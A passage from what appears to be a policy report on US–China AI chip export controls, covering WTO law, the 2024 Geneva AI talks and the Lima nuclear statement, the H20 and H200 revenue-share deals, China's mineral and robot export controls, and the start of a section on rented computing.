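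The United States did this with the steel reports in January 2023. It did so again in February 2026 with a report on China's complaint about American clean-energy tax credits, according to EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026). Nothing suggests that it would treat a report on chips differently.

The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records the 102nd proposal to fill the vacancies on the Appellate Body, made by 132 members on 24 November. The United States refused again. It said the Appellate Body had invented rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and that the United States had listed 56 examples. Members are discussing reforms, including one that would make panel reports final.

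Unlike the United States, China, the European Union and Japan belong to an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals between participants. China could therefore get a final ruling on the Dutch or Japanese controls on chip-making equipment, but not on the American controls that prompted them. Such a case would test much of the same legal argument, but it would also mean a quarrel with countries whose machines Chinese manufacturers still want to buy.

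### Would the chip controls pass?

If a panel heard DS615 and found a breach, the United States would have to fit the controls into one of the three situations, of which the emergency clause is the hardest. It could point to China's large military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, two months before the rule, and argue that they showed latent armed conflict or heightened tension. The 2019 definition is broad enough for that argument. The 2022 panels set a stricter standard, and China would argue that two governments that trade heavily and hold regular talks are not close to a breakdown in relations.

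The clause on military supplies is more promising. The Hong Kong panel remarked that it sets no standard for how grave a situation must be, unlike the clause on emergencies. Jaffe recommends that Washington rely on it as well, and cites news reports that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls. He also draws on the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, who proposed asking how likely a product is to reach a military establishment, how sensitive its military uses are, and whether there is military tension.

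No panel has yet interpreted this clause, and its wording gives China a good reply. In the earlier example of a processor used in both sonar and fish-finders, the clause plainly covers sales to the rival's navy, but a sale to a trawler company does not have "the purpose of supplying a military establishment", even if the navy might later take the processors. The United States would answer that "indirectly" covers such diversion, and that China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it impossible to tell military buyers from civilian ones. If a panel accepted this argument for every buyer in China, it would come close to the reading that Czechoslovakia warned against. The American argument is therefore much stronger for chips going to supercomputers used to design weapons than for the gaming card that BIS brought under its notification rule in 2023.

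The good-faith requirement would probably cause Washington less trouble. China could quote Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead. It could also cite the easing of January 2026, when BIS opened the way to sales of the H200 and the president put a 25 per cent tariff on such chips a day later, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). In the Russian case, Australia suggested that panels look at a government's statements and conduct to see whether it really considers a measure necessary. Under that approach, the tariff would weaken Washington's case. But the Russian panel tolerated mixed motives, and BIS has given far more detailed military reasons than Russia gave for its border rules.

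Jaffe calls the whole dispute a close call. A split result seems at least as likely as a clear win for either side, since the panel in the Saudi case upheld one measure and rejected another. A panel could uphold the limits on supercomputers and the most powerful chips but reject some of the broader rules.

### What a ruling could change

A ruling for China would strengthen its position with third countries, particularly those that Washington asks to adopt similar controls. If WTO members adopted the ruling and the United States did not comply, China could also obtain permission to retaliate with trade measures of equivalent value. However, both governments have already acted without such permission. Washington kept its steel tariffs after the 2022 rulings and raised them to 50 per cent in 2025. Beijing responded to the chip rules of December 2024 with a ban on mineral exports to the United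 States.

China's own export controls also give it a reason to leave DS615 unresolved. It defends them on security grounds, so it might one day need the security exception. A narrow interpretation of the exception would help China against the chip controls but hurt it in the next case about minerals, and a broad one would make the American rules lawful. An unresolved complaint keeps the accusation on the record without risking either ruling, which is probably why China keeps adding to it but has never asked for a panel.

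Winning would not commit Washington to keeping the controls either. Article XXI permits security measures but does not require them, so American officials could win the case and a month later allow the chips to be sold in return for soybean purchases. The separation prediction depends on Beijing believing that Washington will not trade the controls away, and a legal victory would give it no reason to believe that.

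Which defence the United States chooses could matter more to the safety talks than the verdict. To win under the emergency clause, American lawyers would have to argue in public that relations with China were close to collapse, while other American officials were asking China to cooperate on AI. The clause on military supplies would not require that argument.

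## The Geneva AI talks of May 2024

In May 2024, while China's WTO complaint was still pending, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on the dangers of AI. They agreed that the dangers exist, but on little else. Six months later, in Lima, their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the chip controls were still in force and the United States was about to tighten them.

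### From Woodside to Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping arranged the talks when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. They agreed that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI, even though BIS had tightened its chip rule a month earlier. According to a May 2026 account in the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency hotline for AI.

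The delegations met on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists the American leaders as Tarun Chhabra, responsible for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. They brought officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The Japan Times (2024) reported roughly nine officials on each side.

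Before the talks, the White House announced that the American and Chinese governments would exchange views on how each understood the risks of advanced AI and tried to deal with them. Exchanging views is the least demanding of the four levels of safety cooperation. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as another American attempt to hold China back.

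The White House called the talks "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Americans did not explain these concerns, but the newsletter Geopolitechs guessed that they meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese summary, which Geopolitechs translated, also called the exchange constructive. It recorded China's support for a leading role for the United Nations and its "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure" in AI. The ministry uses the same stock wording for protests on many subjects.

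### Why the talks went nowhere

The best-documented explanation is that the chip controls undermined the meeting. The attendees' accounts and the Chinese summary agree that the Chinese delegation raised the controls. Former Biden officials go further, saying that the Chinese tied progress on AI safety to the unwinding of the controls, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* adds that China has often made looser controls a condition for talking about AI at all. Singer (2026) recalls in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that a "chips for safety" deal had already been rejected in 2024.

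The evidence that China demanded relief from the export controls comes mostly from Americans, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry recorded only a protest. If the delegation demanded relief, it was bargaining, and might sign an agreement once it got relief or gave up hope of it. If it only protested, it may have been following instructions, or may have distrusted the United States too much for any concession to help. The controls did not keep China away from the Geneva talks, which took place seven months after BIS tightened them.

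Jake Sullivan put more weight on distrust, telling the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". That fear makes sense for a freeze at current levels, which would make the American lead permanent, but not for a common ceiling on model size, since China could keep building until it reached the ceiling while the United States waited there. Neither government's summary mentions either kind of proposal, so Chinese officials may have been guessing where the conversation would lead. Sullivan's own call for the largest possible lead in chips had given them reason to suspect a trap.

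Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, puts more of the blame on the choice of delegates. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, and the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, give much the same account, in which the discussion drifted into politics and trade. They also say the meeting was about military AI, which neither government's summary mentions.

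The delegate lists only partly support this explanation. Four of the six Chinese bodies deal with science, industry, the economy or the internet, while the two American leaders were a security official and a diplomatic envoy. But the lists include agencies and only a few names, so they don't show how many people on either side knew how developers train and test a model.

China's choice of leader for its delegation is better evidence. Geopolitechs pointed out that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles international negotiations on AI, but that the ministry gave the Geneva talks to its department for North America. Its author, a former practitioner of international law, concluded that Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as part of its relations with Washington, much like climate talks. If that is right, the mismatch resulted partly from the wider quarrel, and sending more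 engineers would not have fixed it. The Chinese delegates may not have been allowed to improvise either. Center told the Hindustan Times that China's "scripted" diplomacy does not work for a subject as new and fluid as AI.

Center also thinks that the Chinese did not take the risks seriously. In a radio interview, WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he said that they were professional and courteous but had decided to "play for geopolitical advantage". Sullivan was milder, saying that the Chinese were not as "AGI-pilled" as the Americans, meaning less convinced that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any intellectual task a person can, would soon transform the world. China was focused on using AI in factories and services, he said, so talk of losing control of it seemed "a bit abstract".

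Other evidence makes it unlikely that Chinese officials simply didn't know about the risks. Two weeks before Woodside, China had joined 27 other countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park in England in declaring that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks. He argues that Chinese technologists watch American AI closely and have fallen behind because they lack computing power, not by choice. But he relies largely on what Chinese laboratory leaders said in 2026, which is weaker evidence of what officials believed in 2024.

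According to Geopolitechs, most Chinese experts cared chiefly about China's right to develop AI and how far American sanctions would reach. Some thought China was already ahead in regulation. Its companies had to watermark AI output, show that they had obtained their training data lawfully and pass safety evaluations, while Congress had passed no comparable law. Geopolitechs also called for concrete research proving that the most extreme risks existed. Someone with these views would see an American warning about runaway AI as coming from a government that relied on voluntary promises from its own companies while restricting China's.

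Chinese commentators did not generally call the talks a failure either. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported experts' view that the meeting was a positive sign. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, in the state newspaper Global Times, cited observers who blamed Washington's "obsession" with competition for hindering cooperation. Neither newspaper was likely to blame Beijing. Geopolitechs, which had more freedom to criticize, called the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but still considered it a success that the two governments had sat down calmly at all.

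### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Donald Trump won the election to succeed Biden. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that armed forces should develop AI prudently.

Biden and Xi still disagreed about chips at the same meeting. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that Xi had objected to the export controls in his opening remarks and that Biden had defended them again. Sullivan said this "small yard, high fence" policy, meaning strict controls on a few technologies, had protected national security and "enhanced our innovation edge". A Chinese listener could hear both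 a security and an economic reason for the controls in that answer. Just over two weeks later, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory.

A reporter reminded Sullivan that China had refused that autumn to sign a similar commitment, a text from a conference in Seoul against using AI in nuclear launches. Asked how China's position had changed, Sullivan said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did.

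The subject probably made the promise much easier to reach. The Japan Times reported that both delegations in Geneva had stressed their wish to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer. People can fear such a war without believing in AGI, and diplomats can negotiate the wording without engineers. The promise also doesn't limit the computing race, because a government can keep it without revealing how many chips it has or slowing the development of any model.

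Former negotiators also regard nuclear risk as an unusually promising topic. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked people who had taken part in official US–China dialogues to rate twelve possible topics for AI talks. They gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. Kimmel ran the poll after Lima, so the rating for nuclear risk may partly reflect the success there.

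### What the two presidents promised

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander call the Lima sentence a mutual declaration. Each country decided independently to keep humans in control, and they negotiated only when and where to announce it. The United States had already stated the policy in its 2022 review of nuclear strategy. China's earlier policy is harder to establish because, according to USIP, an American institute that studies conflict, China had never made such a statement before. But Sullivan saw no imminent danger that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons.

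The sentence covers the decision to use the weapons but does not mention the software that warns leaders of an attack. It also does not define control, so giving an officer three minutes to approve a launch that a computer recommends might count as control. Without inspections, outsiders can hardly check whether a person or a computer makes the decision.

A government could make this promise without trusting the other, because it would probably do worse by breaking it. A country that lets software launch its missiles risks an accidental war, whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this harmony, meaning that each side does what the other wants for its own reasons. In the worked game, by contrast, a state did best by cheating a partner that cooperated.

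China may still have given up slightly more than the United States did. A country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has some reason to automate its retaliation, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for that purpose. RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore, cites an estimate of about 500 Chinese warheads against 3,708 American ones, so Beijing has more reason than Washington to worry about a disarming first strike.

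Sullivan defended the Lima statement mainly as a start, and later called Lima "a breaking of the seal". He warned that two nuclear powers with powerful AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. But a small first step builds trust only if each side can check whether the other has kept its word, and here neither could. Sullivan also had no assurance that the next administration would continue the work. He urged Trump's team to take up the dialogue, but found them uninterested until spring 2026.

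### The episode and the two predictions

The distrust prediction expects exchanges of views to survive longer than other kinds of cooperation. The Geneva talks were only an exchange of views, and they still went badly. If the controls were the main reason, distrust did more harm than predicted. But neither government walked out or cited a new control as its reason for stopping, which would have been the clearest evidence that the controls were to blame. The timing also fits the prediction poorly. A month after one tightening of the controls, the presidents agreed at Woodside to hold talks. By the time they met in Lima, each country had co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI, as the White House noted there.

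The Geneva talks also fit poorly with the separation prediction. The Biden administration showed no sign of trading the controls away, so by that prediction Beijing should have stopped asking and taken whatever safety cooperation it wanted. Instead, if the former officials are right, the Chinese held out. They may have done so because the American election was six months away and they could reasonably have thought that the next president might be willing to make the trade.

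By the time of the Lima meeting, Biden had two months left in office and no prospect of relaxing the controls, so Beijing could not have obtained chips from him by withholding the nuclear sentence. That fits the separation prediction only loosely, because the promise required so little of China that Beijing might have made it even while hoping to bargain over the controls with Trump.

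## Chips and critical minerals in the trade bargaining of 2025 and 2026

Any Chinese officials who hoped that the next American president would bargain over chips were partly right. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Donald Trump's administration stopped sales of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again for a share of the revenue, and then opened the way to sales of a much more powerful chip for a larger share. Meanwhile, China restricted and released metals that American factories need. Both governments called their restrictions security measures, and both relaxed some of them during trade negotiations.

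### The H20 and the 15 per cent

According to Mobile World Live's *Nvidia to write-off $5.5B as US expands chip curbs*, in January 2025 Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance sharply increased their orders for the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, as they shifted towards DeepSeek's low-cost methods. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the chip to China. Officials said the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that the requirement would last indefinitely.

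That was a recognisable security reason, and the one BIS had documented best in 2022. The control also led Nvidia, an American company, to take a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders it could not cancel, about as much as its H20 sales for the whole quarter (Nvidia, 2025).

The indefinite requirement held for about three months. In July the government began to issue licences for sales to approved Chinese buyers, and in August Trump announced the terms, under which Nvidia and its main American rival, AMD, would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the sales. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) quotes Trump as saying he wanted Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, "to pay us as a country something".

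Trump also called the H20 obsolete, which would be a fair reason to relax a control. But four months earlier, officials had wanted to keep the chip out of Chinese supercomputers, and its age does not explain why the government should take a share of the revenue.

Beijing made a separate concession. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July that the administration had made the H20 part of its trade deal with China over rare earth magnets. His statement is the clearest evidence that Washington used a chip control as a bargaining counter, and his department runs the controls.

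The revenue share was never a formal rule. In August, White House spokeswoman Karoline Leavitt said the Commerce Department was still working out "the legality of it", according to Tom's Hardware. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not list the payment as a condition. At the end of August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15 per cent but had published no regulation, Fortune (2025) reported. By then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies. Nvidia eventually reported about $60 million in H20 revenue under the licences, a tiny fraction of what the chip had earned before April.

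### How the 25 per cent works

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for 25 per cent of the sales. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025). The announcement left the older and weaker H100 under stricter rules than the H200 until BIS's January 2026 rule, which also covered weaker chips already on sale in the United States.

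The government collects the 25 per cent as an import tariff, even though the chips are bound for China. Taiwanese factories make the H200 and could ship it straight to China, but BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States and keeps the presumption of denial for shipments from anywhere else. Laboratories must also test samples from each shipment in the United States. The chips therefore have to enter the country, and the importer owes the tariff when they do.

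Two details of the White House proclamation make the duty work as a charge on sales to China. Trump exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products and public bodies, so an importer owes nothing on an H200 bound for a data centre in Texas. He also ruled out drawback, the refund of duty that customs law often gives an importer who re-exports goods. Otherwise, importers could have reclaimed the duty when they shipped the chips to China.

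The security conditions were stricter than any attached to the H20 deal. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, the exporter must certify that no military or intelligence user will receive the chips or use them remotely, and must name any remote users in China and several other countries. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS approval to give undisclosed users the weights of models trained on the chips. These conditions address a real danger. Business Day reports that a review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers found that organisations linked to China's armed forces had sought H200s on the grey market.

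BIS reserves the right to check the certificates, but much of the information comes from the Chinese buyer. CoCom also relied on buyers' letters, and its officials had little faith in them. It is also hard to explain by military use why a Chinese company can apply for H200s in Beijing under case-by-case review while its subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial. American officials could probably inspect a data centre in Singapore more easily.

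### Whether the fee is lawful

The 2018 Act bars any fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that the administration's defenders can argue that the charge is not connected with the licence because it is a tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, the law on imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that Section 232 lets a president impose import fees. Defenders can also argue that a company could avoid the tariff by making its chips in the United States.

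Opponents can reply that the chips would never enter the United States if BIS didn't require them to. Section 232 allows the president to "adjust" imports that endanger security, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that the administration might instead be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". The official finding behind the tariff rests on the country's dependence on foreign chips, since American factories make only about a tenth of the chips it needs. A tariff on chips that are about to leave for China does little to reduce that dependence.

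The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. Courts have allowed charges that roughly match the cost of a service provided to the exporter, but a charge set as a percentage of a chip's value is unrelated to the cost of testing the chip.

No court had interpreted the ban on licence fees by March 2026, and few companies have a reason to seek a ruling. If Nvidia sued and won, it might lose the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in January, but only to see company records. Vivian Dong, who thinks the charges are plainly illegal, lists others who could claim an injury. They include Huawei, which faces a stronger competitor in its home market; American cloud companies that rent chips to Chinese customers; and states that collect less tax when Nvidia's profits fall.

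### Whether a danger can have a price

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, and other officials argued that selling advanced chips to China would discourage Huawei and its Chinese competitors from trying to catch up. According to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*, Trump added that the sales would cut demand for Chinese chips. This would happen partly through software, because Chinese engineers who write programs for Nvidia's chips keep improving Nvidia's tools, while those who have to use Huawei's chips improve Huawei's. On this argument, selling the chips is itself a security measure, because the US can more easily stay ahead of a China that depends on American chips. Ding and Dafoe's point about cumulative advantage supports this argument, since revenue from China also helps pay for the next generation of chips.

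Trump's other reasons were commercial. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him saying the policy would support jobs and "benefit American taxpayers". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in announcing the rule that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, called large exports of the H200 "a significant strategic mistake". He described advanced chips as the one thing holding China back in AI. If he is right, keeping China dependent on American chips would not justify the sales, because Chinese developers would use the chips to close the gap in models, which matters more than the gap in chips. The main question is whether Huawei's progress depends on Chinese customers being forced to buy from it. Beijing can force them to do so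 even if American chips are available, which weakens Sacks's case.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected to the bargain itself, saying it signaled to China and America's allies that security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, former officials said past administrations had refused Beijing's attempts to negotiate on such terms.

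Charging for a security risk can make sense. A tax equal to the security cost that Gowa described would stop sales whose security cost exceeds the company's profit and let the others go ahead. But a 25 per cent charge can be too low. In the earlier example, a sale of processors earned a company $20 million and cost its government $30 million. If the sale price was $60 million, a 25 per cent charge would take $15 million and leave the company a $5 million profit. The sale would go ahead although the country would lose $10 million overall. A charge of $30 million would have prevented it.

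Nobody in the administration tied either rate to an estimate of harm. The fee is the same whether a chip trains a shopping model or a model for finding software flaws. Some harms also have no sensible price, as Hoffmann argued about vital interests. The critics are therefore right about this fee, though a government could in principle design a better one.

### The chips that China turned away

Sacks's argument depended on China buying the chips. After Washington issued the H20 licences, officials in Beijing discouraged leading Chinese technology companies from buying the chip and later forbade some purchases. When Trump approved the H200, officials called emergency meetings with the same companies to ask how many they needed. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Nvidia planned to start with 40,000 to 80,000 chips, and that one proposal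 in Beijing would require buyers to purchase a set ratio of Chinese chips alongside them.

China approved H200 imports slowly and in small amounts. Nvidia took a $400 million charge for unsold H200s in the first half of 2026, according to The Korea Times. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* describes a July report that Beijing would allow fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training models, and wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese processors. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 each. By November, some 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, three times the reported ceiling.

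The sales that went through were worth $2.4 billion in Nvidia's third quarter, about 2 per cent of its revenue. At 25 per cent, the tariff would come to at most $600 million. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips. She gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Huang had resigned the week before over reports about his private life, including a relationship with a woman whom American authorities linked to Chinese intelligence. BIS had issued its rule on rented computing the day before Kress's announcement. Asked the following week whether Beijing was negotiating to buy chips, Guo Jiakun only referred back to China's stated position on the controls, Global Times reported.

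Chinese companies wanted the H200, which is better for training than anything China makes. By the end of October an eight-chip server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. So the government, not the companies, refused the chip, and there are good reasons for a government to want fewer of them than its companies do.

One reason for Chinese companies to avoid American chips is the risk of another cut-off. Suppose the chips save a company 30 units of money a year compared with Huawei's, and suddenly losing them would cost it 100 in delayed projects and rewritten software. Buying them would lose money on average if the chance of a cut-off in any year exceeded 30 per cent. A planner in Beijing might reasonably put the chance above that, because the supply stopped twice in the nineteen months after April 2025, first because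 Washington required a licence and then because Nvidia ended shipments itself.

Gowa's reasoning about trade also applies to the importing country. When Alibaba buys from Nvidia, Huawei loses an order that would have paid for its next design. Alibaba has no reason to consider that loss, but Beijing does. Sacks had said in public that the sales were meant to slow Huawei down, which gave Chinese officials a strong reason to limit them. Allowing a few H200s for training and reserving the rest of the market for domestic chips gives China most of the benefit of Nvidia's chips while Huawei loses fewer orders. The research firm TrendForce estimated that Chinese suppliers were on course for nearly 80 per cent of the country's AI server market in 2026.

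Beijing may also have refused the H200 as a bargaining tactic. If China shows it doesn't need the chip, access to it is a weaker concession, and China has room to ask for something better. No Chinese official has said this was the aim, and the wish for self-reliance is enough to explain the refusal.

### Gallium, rare earths and the October rules

Between August 2023 and September 2024, China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, used in chips and fibre-optic cables, and antimony, used in ammunition and flame retardants. In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened the chip rules, China banned sales of all three to the United States. China produces 99 per cent of the world's raw gallium. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that American companies ran short and that some imported the metals through third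 countries.

Rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets in electric motors and missile guidance, came next. China put export controls on seven of them in April 2025, just after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. On 9 October it announced much broader rules, which Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes as the first in which China claimed authority over foreign-made goods containing its rare earths. The threshold was 0.1 per cent of value, so a listed product worth $10,000 would need a Chinese licence if it contained $10 of Chinese rare earths. The rules also covered some goods that foreigners make with Chinese rare earth technology.

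Chinese officials had evidently studied the American system. Their claim over foreign-made goods resembles the American foreign direct product rule, which Guo calls "long-arm jurisdiction". They also extended their restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one, ten days after BIS did much the same on 29 September.

China officially justified the controls on security grounds. Xinhua's *China announces export control measures on superhard materials, rare earths, battery-related items* (2025) reported that the goods had both civilian and military uses, that the controls served national security and non-proliferation, and that they were "not targeted at any country". The commerce ministry said that foreigners had been passing Chinese rare earths on for military use. But its spokesman also presented the rules as a response to the American change of 29 September, according to Mondaq's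 *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025), which notes that the rules covered a wide range of commercial goods, whether or not these were relevant to security.

A Chinese official could defend the breadth of China's controls with BIS's own argument, since the same magnet can go into a car or a missile and the ministry can't follow it through every factory. The October rules were narrower than the American ones on one point. Military users and listed companies faced a presumption of refusal, but the ministry promised to approve lawful civilian applications. Washington has made no such promise to civilian buyers of the most advanced AI chips in China. How far the ministry would have kept its promise is unknown, because the most ambitious part of the rules never took effect.

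### The Busan truce

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China agreed to suspend the October rules for a year once Washington's own suspensions began, according to Shorouk News, an Egyptian newspaper. Washington suspended its September rule on subsidiaries for a year. Trump also halved a 20 per cent tariff he had imposed over fentanyl, and the two sides agreed to expand farm trade, including in soybeans. As part of a trade deal, each government thus suspended an export control that it had justified on security grounds a few weeks earlier.

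Ten days later China also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, until 27 November 2026. Exporters still need licences for the metals, and the ban on supplying American military users stayed in force.

The suspensions were due to expire in November 2026, but in September the two governments extended their truce to 10 January 2027 after talks in New York and Washington. Global Times' *China, US extend Kuala Lumpur trade arrangement to Jan 10* (2026) reported the Chinese commerce ministry's view that the extension gave both sides room to assess how the arrangement was working. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said that month that the US had taken "off the table" export controls "that are national security issues". After the US decisions on the H20 and H200 chips, Chinese negotiators had reason to wonder which controls he meant.

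On 9 November China extended the pause on its October rules to 10 January. A week later BIS issued its rule on rented computing, and China's commerce ministry said the rule violated the leaders' understandings. China could have retaliated by letting its suspended metals ban return on 28 November, but it extended that suspension too, through 27 January.

China deliberately kept the extension short. Zhao Minghao, an expert on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that China was preserving the truce and keeping the AI dispute from spreading, but that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" if Washington's next chip measure goes further, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the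 German Marshall Fund in Washington noted that China had suspended its measures against the United States without dismantling the licensing system behind them. China could restore the ban with one announcement or by letting the suspension expire.

### Robots that walk

On 30 November, six days after extending the metals suspension, China announced export controls on walking robots, to start on 29 December. They cover machines that meet any of several criteria, such as a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour, a jump of 60 centimetres or steady operation at −30 °C. A commerce ministry spokesperson said such robots can be used for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, as Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026) reports.

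Those criteria plausibly describe a robot that an army would want. The controls on knowledge are much broader. They cover four kinds of software and ten kinds of technology designed for legged robots of any type, including hands, sensors and training systems, but exempt some basic research.

Chinese companies shipped 97 per cent of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026, so China has a lead to protect. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) called China's export controls on humanoid robots a tit-for-tat move, since Washington had restricted some foreign robots in July. It also quotes Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, who sees Beijing systematically identifying and controlling technologies in which its companies play a key role. Shares in Unitree, a leading Chinese robot maker, fell by as much as 9.2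 per cent, but, as with Nvidia's losses, this is poor evidence of the government's motive.

### Both sides under the five tests

| Test | US controls on the H20 and H200 | China's metals ban | China's October 2025 rules | China's robot controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Keeping chips out of a supercomputer; later also jobs and American leadership | National security | Keeping rare earths from foreign armed forces; answering a US rule | Guarding against military use |
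| Legal basis | Defence law for the licence, law on security-related imports for the fee | Export control law | Export control law | Export control, trade and customs laws |
| Fit to military use | Moderate | Moderate | Loose | Fair for the machines, loose for software and know-how |
| Bargaining | Relaxed for revenue and in a trade deal | Suspended in a truce | Suspended in a truce | Not yet known |
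| Who is denied | At first all of China; from 2026 military users and buyers without a licence | At first all US buyers; since the truce, military users | Mainly military users and listed companies | Nobody outright, but exporters need a licence |

All four pass the first two tests, which are easy. The bargaining row separates them most clearly, and it counts against both Washington and Beijing. It also bears on the charge of coercion in the narrow sense of threatening harm to obtain a concession. Lutnick's account of the H20 deal supports that charge against Washington, and China's use of rare earths in the same negotiations supports it equally well against Beijing.

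Some of these trades can reasonably be defended on security grounds. American missiles and fighter aircraft need rare earth magnets, so a government that releases a middling chip to secure its supply of magnets may be exchanging one security interest for a larger one. The test is only whether it gave up the control for something unrelated to the danger. China could make the same argument for suspending its metals ban to stop a damaging escalation. This defence doesn't cover the revenue share, which did not improve safety in any way.

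Both governments refused to trade away some restrictions. Washington never licensed Nvidia's newest chips for China, and it kept military buyers out of the H200 scheme. China kept its ban on supplying the American armed forces throughout the truce. These restrictions look much more like security measures than the broad controls around them, but they are also the hardest to enforce, because a civilian buyer can always pass goods on.

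The bargaining changed the calculation behind the separation prediction for safety talks. In the earlier example, a safety agreement was worth 3 to China and relief from chip controls 10, so holding out for both made sense if the chance of success was above 0.23. Washington raised Beijing's estimate of that chance by allowing sales of the H20 and then the H200. But China's refusal to buy suggests that such relief was worth less to it than before. If it is worth only 2, holding out makes sense only if the chance is above 0.6. Relief on Nvidia's newest chips or on chip-making machines, which Washington has not offered, could still be worth much more.

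## Controls on rented computing and on access to models

The bargaining over the H20 and the H200 concerned chips that Chinese companies could own, but for several years those companies could also rent American chips in other countries, including newer ones that Washington never licensed for sale to China. BIS moved to restrict these rentals in November 2026. Five months earlier, Washington had limited foreign access to two finished AI models. American officials gave security reasons for both controls, but the exemptions and thresholds are better evidence of their purpose.

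### Why renting fell outside the controls

Export law deals with things that cross a border. When a company in Hangzhou rents a thousand chips in Malaysia, it sends its data and program over a network and gets the finished model weights back, while the chips stay in Malaysia. In guidance dating from 2009, BIS concluded that the export rules did not apply to the supply of computing capacity. WilmerHale quotes BIS as saying that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The weights do travel to China, but no American rule controlled them until 2025.

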